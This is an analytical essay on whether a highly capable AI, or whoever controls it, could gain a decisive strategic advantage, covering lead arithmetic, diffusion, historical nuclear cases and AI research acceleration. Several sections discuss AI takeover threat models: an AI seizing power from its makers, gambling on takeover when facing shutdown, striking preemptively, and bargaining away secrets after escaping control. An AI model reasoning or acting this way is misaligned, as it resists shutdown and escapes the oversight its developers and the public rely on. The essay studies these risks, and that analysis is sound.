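# Whether a very capable AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else

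## What the winner-take-all scenario claims and what would count as winning

The winner-take-all scenario is a forecast that the first sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the people who control it, could overpower every rival and remain dominant permanently. Some who accept the forecast want their own country to build such a system first. Others want nobody to build it, because they expect the winner to be the AI itself.

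Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. Such a loop might take AI from AGI to superintelligence.

The British mathematician Irving John Good described such a loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints his argument that, because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would then never need to invent anything else, Good wrote, provided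 the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo quotes this condition, but many retellings omit it.

Good's argument is about who would be cleverest, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked who would then be in charge. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself. It might let its inhabitants pursue quite different goals, as a liberal state does.

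In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor with this advantage could use it to create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, but might never do so.

### Two possible winners

Who wins in this scenario depends on Good's proviso that the machine is docile. If it is, the winner is whoever gives it orders, which could be a state, a company or perhaps a handful of people; otherwise, the machine wins. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly along this line. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to progress about as fast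 and become about as powerful, but think humanity will lose control of it. A third camp expects AI to replace a great deal of human labour without letting anyone prevail over everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, also lists AI takeover and human takeover as separate risks.

These contenders start from different positions. A state already has territory, taxes and an army, and its main opponents are foreign. A company has none of these and must first overcome its own government. An AI acting for itself runs on hardware that belongs to somebody else, so its first opponents are its makers, unless they voluntarily give it power. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) lists competitive pressure, ethical conviction, misplaced confidence in the system's safety and desperation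 as reasons they might. Evidence about one contender therefore transfers poorly to another. For example, proof that the United States could use AI to disarm China would not show that an AI acting for itself could seize power from both.

### The argument as three conditions

Whoever the winner is supposed to be, the scenario needs all of the following to be true:

1. A large lead arises and lasts. A lead is how far one actor's AI is ahead of the next, in calendar time or in amount of progress. It must survive diffusion, the spread of a technology to others through copying, trade, publication, theft or hiring.
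2. Task skill converts into goal attainment. Task skill is the ability to do a specified piece of work whose result can be judged on its own, such as proving a theorem. Goal attainment means bringing about a chosen state of the world when other people and physical limits stand in the way.
3. At least one route succeeds against resistance. The route might be military, economic, or independent action by an AI or a small group, and the opponents will do what they can to block it.

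Proponents usually present the winner-take-all scenario as a single sequence of steps. As Amadori and colleagues reconstruct it, AI takes over AI research, so even a small initial gap starts to widen by itself. The leader's AI then designs new weapons and defences, which the leader uses to neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. Critics dispute different steps. Some expect secrets to leak before the gap widens. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose objection appears in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* collects further doubts, including that a "wonderweapon" may need slow and expensive physical experiments, and that a victim may keep enough weapons to retaliate.

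Each condition also has a weak reading and a strong one. A writer who publishes as Mateusz, working with the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes two claims. The weaker is that AI capable of conferring a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all. The stronger is that the United States can build it soon enough, in today's circumstances, to justify the investment. The weaker claim is easy to accept because it specifies no date or rival, but governments deciding whether to race need to know whether the stronger one is true.

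### How much advantage is decisive?

People who agree that AI will bring "dominance" often mean different outcomes. World domination in Bostrom's sense is the most demanding, because the winner must be able to overcome every rival, including future ones, and then stay dominant.

Pimpale proposes a definition that is easier to check. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can keep developing its own technology while stopping all others from developing anything stronger, and has the political will to do so (a condition that needs separate treatment). This is close to what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act", in which somebody uses a well-behaved AI to halt every competing AI project. The rivals might keep their governments, their land and at first their nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that the advantage is still decisive because an actor who keeps advancing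 while everyone else stands still will eventually dominate. That is plausible, but the halt has to hold for years against states that can hide laboratories and still threaten war with the weapons they already have. A treaty with strong penalties would also meet the definition, and the winner would then be the coalition that runs it.

Disarming one rival is a narrower achievement, since it would leave the other nuclear powers armed. The attacker would have to destroy or disable that rival's forces so thoroughly that it could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is called a second strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) popularised the race argument, expects a superintelligent military to succeed at this.

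Lasting economic dominance is a different kind of advantage. The research organisation RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The follower may be poor and dependent but still have military forces, such as submarines.

The last threshold is a catastrophe, which can happen without anyone winning. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk of serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. This doesn't require a superhuman mind, since, as Sotala points out, anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could already start a world war. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would far exceed this threshold without dominating anything.

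Being much stronger than an opponent is not enough to meet the higher thresholds. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to get the political results it wanted from far weaker opponents. A more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently repelled attempts at contact. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a modern navy could certainly take North Sentinel, but no state has enough to gain from doing so, as Mateusz partly concedes. The cases do show that imposing one's will by means the stronger side finds morally acceptable can remain hard even with an enormous advantage in technology.

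The favourite example on the other side is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men each time. Participants argued about this example in an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, led by Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*. The sceptics pointed to epidemics and the local allies who joined the Spanish in large numbers. One reply was that an AI could recruit human factions too. That seems a fair reply, but it changes the claim to one in which the small force with better technology won partly because its opponents were divided and ill.

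### The opponents of the day

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on how capable everyone else is. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough now. Sotala applies the point to biological weapons, where the skill an attacker needs depends on how good the world's defences are at the time.

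Whether an AI could gain a decisive advantage depends on what the other side has as well as on the AI's own abilities. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 usable flaws in a rival's military networks as they stood last year. If the rival's somewhat older model has already found and repaired 900 of them, the attacker is left with 100, which may not open any system that matters. Against a rival with no AI, the attacker would have had all 1,000. A forecaster who imagines next year's attacker fighting last year's defender has assumed the large lead that the first condition is supposed to establish.

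### Whether willingness belongs in the definition

Bostrom distinguishes the ability to dominate from the decision to do so. Pimpale includes "plausible political will" in the definition of a decisive advantage, arguing that an option an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count. Pimpale's example is a bioweapon that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a chosen few. Under this definition, the weapon could give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group, which might accept that result, but not to a democracy, which would not.

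It is partly right to include an actor's willingness to use its abilities in the definition of a decisive strategic advantage, because an ability is of little use if using it would do the actor more harm than winning is worth. But under that definition, an election or a coup could create a decisive strategic advantage overnight, with no change in anyone's technology. The definition also obscures the most important question when the actor is a machine, which is whether it would use an ability that a human government would choose not to use. It is clearer to describe the ability together with the losses from using it, and then ask whether the particular actor would accept those losses.

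An actor's willingness to use a capability also matters, and how much may depend on whether the capability has to stay secret. Some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, still work after their owner reveals them, so a believable threat may be enough. Others, such as a hidden drone swarm, work only while they stay secret. Pimpale expects secret capabilities to do more harm because their owner cannot threaten others with them and so has to use them.

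### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, is a good historical test of these distinctions. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, officials and advisers concluded at a meeting on 31 May 1945 that the country should try to keep its superiority, but conceded that it could not keep the secrets for long. President Truman expected the monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog examines a 1945 document in which planners were already working out what stockpile they would need to cripple an enemy at the very start of a war.

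People proposed two ways of turning the American nuclear monopoly into something permanent. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann argued for using force, by launching or threatening a first strike before the Soviet Union could arm itself. The other proposal was an international agreement, the Baruch plan of 1946. The United States would have given up its monopoly, and a United Nations agency would have taken control of uranium and thorium mining and of nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto in these matters. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union would be outvoted and refused.

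Pimpale writes that the United States never took the idea of using force beyond a strategy exercise, and the standard explanation is restraint. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, said of nuclear war, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Bostrom also stresses the harm such a war would have done, and says only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one.

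The records suggest that the United States also lacked the ability. *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (Department of Energy, 1993) lists 2 weapons in the American arsenal in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Delivering them was harder than making them. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) counts 22 bombers able to carry an atomic weapon in 1947. Crews had outdated target folders and would have had to fly one-way missions to some targets. Broiler, a war plan from that year, called for 34 bombs on 24 cities, when the stockpile held 13. Its planners had little access to the real figures and had assumed at least 100. The Soviet Union and its eastern European allies could field 250 divisions in 1948, while the western side had fewer than 20.

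In May 1949 a committee of American officers (Harmon, Rice and colleagues) estimated what the existing plan to bomb 70 Soviet target areas over about 30 days would achieve if every bomb got through. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* predicted up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, which the Soviet Union could in time repair. It concluded that the attack would not by itself bring capitulation. For most Soviet citizens, the attack would confirm what their government had told them about the West and strengthen their will to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of western Europe and the Middle East, though fuel shortages would weaken them later.

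Harmon and colleagues thought that using the bomb early in a war would bring very great advantages, as one part of a larger campaign. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treated the psychological findings as informed opinion and expected the damage to slow Soviet recovery considerably. The study covers an opening attack, whereas in the discussion that Grace led, one participant argued that the United States could have attacked with its first few bombs and kept building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Nobody can test what would have happened, but the burden of proof now lies with those who think the monopoly was decisive, because under the one official estimate that assumed perfect delivery, the Soviet Union would still have been undefeated. The American arsenal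 also did not become large until the year the monopoly ended.

The United States did not dominate the world, and neither force nor treaty stopped the Soviet programme. The country also lacked the means to disarm the Soviet army. By the committee's figures, the opening attack alone would have fallen short even of Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths. An AI that could also build its own factories and bombers would not face the shortages of 1947, but its ability to build them is a further claim that needs its own argument.

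### Would a machine show the same restraint?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists factors that hold human organisations back from using a decisive advantage, and gives a reason why each might well not restrain an artificial agent.

The more resources people and states have, the less they value additional ones. A person will not usually stake everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and a state will not risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding tenfold. An AI could have goals for which each additional unit of resources is worth as much as the last, so it might take gambles that a government would not.

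Both of Bostrom's bets break even on average, so a machine that values resources in direct proportion to their amount would be indifferent to them, and would take them if the odds were slightly better. Suppose an AI can securely count on 1 percent of the world's resources, and a takeover attempt yields everything or nothing. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, it should try as soon as its chance of success exceeds 1 percent. If it values them by the square root of their amount, the chance must exceed 10 percent. With a secure share of 25 percent, the two thresholds become 25 and 50 percent. If the AI has no secure share, for instance because its makers are about to shut it down, any chance of success is worth taking under either rule.

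The AI's attitude to risk and what it stands to lose therefore both matter, and developers may be able to influence them. *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (listed on Forethought's *Our research* page), argues for training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value. Whether such training would hold in a very capable system is an open question, but the proposal does mean that Bostrom's gambler is one of several possible designs.

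Bostrom also argues that humans often do not maximise anything. They settle for good enough, obey moral rules whatever the payoff, or act out a role, and an AI need not do any of these. He is right that such an AI is possible, but that is little evidence about the systems people will actually train. Developers who want an AI to respect firm prohibitions will at least try to instil them.

Uncertainty also deters people from starting revolutions, since revolutions so often disappoint those who start them. A superintelligence might understand its situation better, but that could equally show it that the attempt would fail. An AI with rivals may also be unable to wait until it is sure. Sotala describes two AIs that could each win with enough preparation, and that each fear the other will move first. Either might strike early at poor odds, knowing it has no decisive advantage, because its odds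 are getting worse.

Internal coordination is another problem. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power and disenfranchise the rest, nothing then stops thirty-five of the sixty from doing the same to the other twenty-five, and so on. Each of the hundred therefore has reason to uphold the old rules. Bostrom holds that an AI that is a single unified agent cannot have this problem, and for such an agent the reasoning is sound. But a real system might run as thousands of copies and successive versions, and whether they would all share one goal would have to be tested. Bostrom's argument may apply more strongly to human winners, because a small group whose AI did the work of soldiers and officials would have far fewer accomplices to fear.

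The remaining inhibition is the harm and loss that conquest involves. World conquest by nuclear war would have been monstrous even in 1946. Bostrom imagines a technological lead so large that one nation could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with no deaths, or could persuade their populations to lay down their arms. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* gives a more general version. Strong agents mostly trade with weak ones because conquest takes a lot of resources and tends to destroy the weaker party's most valuable asset, its ability to work. An AI that could copy itself onto captured hardware would lose much less by conquering, though Hoffman also notes that a defender could rig its hardware to become useless on capture. Bostrom's push-button case makes restraint less likely only by assuming that the winner can already win completely with little harm or loss, so it isn't evidence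 that such a victory is possible.

Bostrom's list weakens the argument that a machine would hold back because Truman did in 1949. It doesn't address the fact that the United States also had limited means to use its advantage.

### Proving a low threshold and concluding a high one

The most common mistake in this debate is to show that an AI could reach one of the lesser thresholds and then write as though world domination followed. Usually a single word, such as "win" or "dominate", is used for both outcomes. Each version of the mistake skips a particular step in the argument.

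| What the argument establishes | What its author concludes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An AI could help to kill ten million people | An AI could take over the world | The attacker survives, and can govern or replace what is left |
| One state could disarm one nuclear rival | That state could dictate to everyone | The other nuclear powers submit, and the defeated rival cannot rearm |
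| One economy could outgrow all others for good | Its government could impose its will | The poorer states can no longer threaten unbearable damage |
| One actor could stop rival AI projects this year | Its supremacy is permanent | The halt holds for decades, including against hidden projects |

Mateusz argues that an AI might be able to wreck or badly destabilise civilisation even if it could not help any particular side win. Mateusz therefore explicitly rejects the sceptics' inference that the danger is exaggerated because no country can expect a decisive strategic advantage from AI. A race between two governments that both wrongly expect a decisive advantage could also be dangerous, leaving heavily armed rivals in a stand-off that neither can win.

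## Estimating how far ahead a leader could get and stay

The importance of one AI laboratory's three-month lead over another depends on how much research a laboratory completes in three months. Arguments for a decisive advantage usually multiply a modest lead in calendar time by a very large increase in the pace of research. The multiplication is sound, but it assumes that the follower stays slow and learns nothing from the leader, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

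### How AI research could feed on itself

Today's AI companies have a concrete version of Good's feedback loop. When researchers find an algorithm that gets more out of the same chips, the company can run more or better AI researchers on those chips, and they look for the next improvement. But ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the loop could either speed up or die away.

Which of these happens depends on a number called *r*. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) estimates *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If *r* is 2, software efficiency doubles twice each time the total research effort to date doubles.

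Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling efficiency doubles the research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months and *r* is 2, the next three take about 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months, and efficiency grows without limit within 14 months unless something outside the model stops it. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes four months. If *r* is one half, the first three doublings take 4, 8 and 16 months, and progress keeps slowing.

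It is easy to overestimate *r* because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and calculates that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26, a gain of about 3.3 times. But part of that gain comes from the larger training run. At the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, the new algorithms do only as well as the old ones would have done with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. The smaller figure applies to an intelligence explosion, because the stock of chips hardly grows during one. Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice and asks companies to publish the data that would show whether it is.

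AI does not yet do all the research, and partial automation speeds up progress much less than people tend to expect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the research labour, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms are only one source of AI progress.

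### How fast research is moving now

The best available measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic from the inside. In November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

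The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on that index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight. Using 12 instead of 1.9 to calculate Anthropic's lead would overstate it about sixfold.

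A doubling in the speed of progress does not necessarily mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. The likely cause was reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration around that time on three of the four measures it examined. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 came from the same step, taken later. If so, each company sped up once, and there is no sign yet of a feedback loop in which AI keeps accelerating AI research.

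METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to favour METR's explanation. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

OpenAI's own data show a much sharper acceleration. They concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to whatever actually came next, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability of the right continuation therefore rose from about 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

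*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, which is a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is getting under way. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) similarly attributes it to OpenAI solving a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applying two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the steep line will flatten once that backlog is cleared. However, OpenAI also says that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

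The backlog explanation still matters for estimating leads, because a laboratory can evidently pull ahead suddenly, without any feedback loop, when several slow projects finish together. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's figures, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal within months.

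Pretraining loss alone is a poor measure of a lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Kaplan compared three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which all had losses of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Two rivals could therefore have models with the same loss but very different capabilities.

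Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than larger training runs to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A lead based on algorithms is fragile, because a follower can steal or rediscover an algorithm far more easily than it can build a data centre. But the leader can also hide an algorithm more easily than a data centre, which satellites can photograph.

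Algorithmic progress also helps followers because it reduces the computing power needed to match earlier results. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier, widely used estimate, for pretraining alone, was a factor of about three per year. At MIRI's rates, a follower that waits three months needs only about a third to a half of the leader's computing power to reach the same point, but in a fast race three months may be too late.

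### Gaps between laboratories and countries

The top-ranked public model has often been overtaken quickly. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 beat it 16 days later. OpenAI then led for seven months, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November. OpenAI regained the lead 23 days later with GPT-5.2 Pro. The record rose by 14 points between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026, or about 1.25 points a month. At that rate, GPT-5.2 Pro's 2-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro equalled about seven weeks of progress, though this is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

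A single score can also hide that different companies lead in different skills. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166 points, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that it led in mathematics and not in software engineering. Software engineering is probably the more useful skill for speeding up AI research.

Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own data, splitting the text into pieces in the same way, which allows an unusually direct comparison. It reported a loss of 0.819, which is 0.059 worse than the OpenAI model that scored about 0.76. The same gap would represent 2.7 years of progress at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but about four and a half months at the pace since February 2026. Anyone who quotes a lead in months should therefore say which pace they have assumed.

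These comparisons leave out each company's best unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, because METR included unreleased models. A company that kept its strongest system for its own researchers could have a lead that would not appear in any public ranking.

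Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. That estimate predates most of the acceleration in 2026 and compares published models, so it's only a rough guide to what each country has now.

### Three months at 10 and 100 times normal speed

Suppose a leader's AI takes over its research today, and a follower reaches the same point three months later. If the leader's research now runs at 10 times the normal speed, the leader will make 2.5 years of ordinary progress in those three months. At 100 times the normal speed, it will make 25 years of progress.

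This is the strongest case for a decisive lead. It doesn't require an unusually long initial gap, because the gaps between laboratories and between countries have often been as long as three months. With a seven-month lead, the figures would be almost 6 years and 58 years.

The result changes a great deal if the follower does anything other than work at its old pace for those three months.

| What the follower does during the three months | Gap afterwards if the leader works at 10 times normal speed | Gap afterwards at 100 times |
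|---|---|---|
| Works at the normal pace | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Works at the normal pace and copies half of the leader's new progress | 1.25 years | 12.5 years |
| Works at half the leader's pace | 1.5 years | 12.75 years |
| Works at nine-tenths of the leader's pace | 0.5 years | 2.75 years |
| Works at the leader's full pace | 0.25 years | 0.25 years |

The gaps are in years of ordinary progress. The last three rows include the follower's initial three-month lag.

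Copying half of the leader's progress only halves the gap, and half of 25 years is still a very large lead. Nearly matching the leader's speed reduces the gap far more, and a follower might do that by using the leader's own products. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's best public models may help engineers more than OpenAI's internal ones do, and that many people at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's models. If so, a leader that sells its best systems also helps its rivals move faster.

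How the gap changes next depends on whether the leader keeps accelerating. If both sides now work at 10 times normal speed, the gap stays at 2.5 years of ordinary progress, or three months on the calendar. If the leader has reached 100 times normal speed while the follower is at 10, the gap grows by another 22.5 years in the following three months. If the leader reaches a limit and stops advancing, the follower catches up in three months.

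At the speed METR measured, the same three-month lead equals about six months of progress at the earlier pace. The large figures therefore depend on an acceleration that has not yet happened. They also cover only progress in AI research, and factories, clinical trials and test ranges would not necessarily speed up with it.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial revolution

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even gradual progress could give one leader a decisive advantage. Many people had instead expected AI to develop like the industrial revolution, only faster, with many countries improving together and none getting far enough ahead to dominate.

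Kokotajlo accepted the comparison but drew a different conclusion. In the industrial era, a country with a 30-year technological lead could probably have conquered everyone else. Kokotajlo's example is the Germany of 1939 transported back to 1910. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 10 to 100, the equivalent lead is 3.6 months to 3 years. Technology projects often have leads of that length, so one project might be able to take over the world even if progress was never sudden. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain this ability at 30 percent or more.

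In a January 2021 review of the post, Kokotajlo withdrew part of the argument. The mistake was to confuse a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that nobody else has, and the rest of the field discovers 10 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If the field speeds up tenfold, to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. The lead needed for domination has shrunk from 30 years to 3, but the leader's actual lead has shrunk by the same factor, so it would still need a lead 10 times as long as the one it has.

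The argument can still work if the leader produces nearly all of its progress itself and keeps it secret. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating down the same ramp. If one starts three seconds after the other, it stays three seconds behind while the distance between them grows. But if most progress comes from shared discoveries, this is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

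How far ahead a leader can stay therefore depends largely on how much of its progress comes from discoveries that its rivals don't share. AI that does research inside a single company would increase that share, because its results need not pass through universities, conferences or many human employees. But recent history gives some evidence that rivals can catch up. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic took the same step as OpenAI about a year later and then overtook it.

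### Why being first to a high level may not be enough

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing to build AGI, illustrate the point about up-to-date opponents with numbered levels of AI capability. A country with AI at level 30 may be able to dominate one at level 15, but that does not mean it could dominate one at level 29. If progress is reasonably continuous and rivals are close, the first country to reach level 30 will face opponents at level 28 or 29.

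Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point can be combined with the lead arithmetic. Suppose each level takes six months at the normal pace and domination requires a gap of 15 levels, or 7.5 years of normal progress. A leader can turn a three-month lead into that gap only if its research runs at 30 times normal speed while the follower stays at the normal pace. If the follower copies half of the new progress, the leader's research must run at 60 times normal speed.

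Nobody knows whether the required gap is 15 levels or 2, and the levels may not be equally important. For example, one level might bring a reliable way to find missile submarines, and a lead of that single level could matter enormously. Governments can also take years to adopt what their companies have built, so a follower at level 29 in the laboratory may still be using level 20 in its armed forces. In a conflict, the level in use is the one that counts.

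### What shrinks a lead

Followers can catch up most easily by reading what the leader publishes. AI companies now treat even indirect information about their methods as valuable. OpenAI hesitated to publish its loss figures because they show competitors where it stands. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report partly by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He has also acknowledged that revealing how much computing power Claude models use could hurt Anthropic competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Even if a leader keeps its methods secret, followers can still discover them independently or learn them from employees who change jobs.

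Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets a follower acquire some of a stronger model's skills without knowing how the leader produced them. But the follower needs access to the stronger model, so a leader can prevent distillation by not releasing its best systems. Withholding them means giving up revenue that the leader may need to pay for its next data centre.

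Stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a more drastic way to catch up. The thief gets the finished system and is level with the leader that day, however large the gap was, but might not stay level. Suppose the thief has fewer chips, so the stolen model makes its research 3 times as fast while the original makes the leader's 10 times as fast. After three months, the leader would again be ahead, by 1.75 years of ordinary progress. To stay close, the thief would have to keep stealing weights or find more chips.

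Delays in stealing research matter more as research speeds up. A spy who delivers everything the leader has discovered, but a month late, keeps the follower one month behind. If research runs at 10 times normal speed, that month equals 10 months of ordinary progress, and at 100 times it equals more than 8 years. If AI speeds up research but copying still depends on human spies and officials, even excellent espionage may not prevent a very large gap.

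Sabotage could narrow the gap by slowing the leader. A rival might corrupt training data, plant faults in software or interfere with the supply of chips. Unnoticed sabotage can do more damage, because the leader may spend weeks building on bad results. Bombing a data centre or its power supply would be easier to notice. The leader could lose months of computing, but backup copies of the model and the researchers' knowledge would probably survive elsewhere.

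The leader could also lose control of its own AI. The technical lead would remain, but the AI would hold it and might bargain with the follower or give the follower the leader's secrets. Precautions against losing control also take time. Kaplan proposes that companies wait before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor. A company with a three-month lead that waits one month loses a third of that lead, unless its rivals wait too.

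### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on the leader's vulnerability to sabotage. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed.

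The reasoning is that a leading state's AI project could threaten a rival's survival, either because the leading state may come to dominate everyone else or because it may lose control of its AI, which could harm everyone. The rival therefore has good reason to intervene before the project is finished. It can begin with espionage, move on to covert cyberattacks on training runs, and finally attack data centres or power stations physically. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the major powers are already in roughly this position because AI projects are easier to damage than to protect. They recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

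If this is right, a decisive lead is unlikely even when the technology would permit one. A rival could prevent it by delaying the leader's research without matching it, for example by attacking large data centres, which are much easier targets than submarines.

But the rival has to know when to act. A country can see a rival's missile launch, whereas an AI project might cross the important threshold by finding a new algorithm, with no visible change to its building. This problem looks worse on Kaplan's figures. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 32,000 chips can carry out 10^26 operations in three months. A large company could hide a training run of that size among its ordinary work. Hiding a whole programme of AI research would be harder, because experiments also need a lot of computing power.

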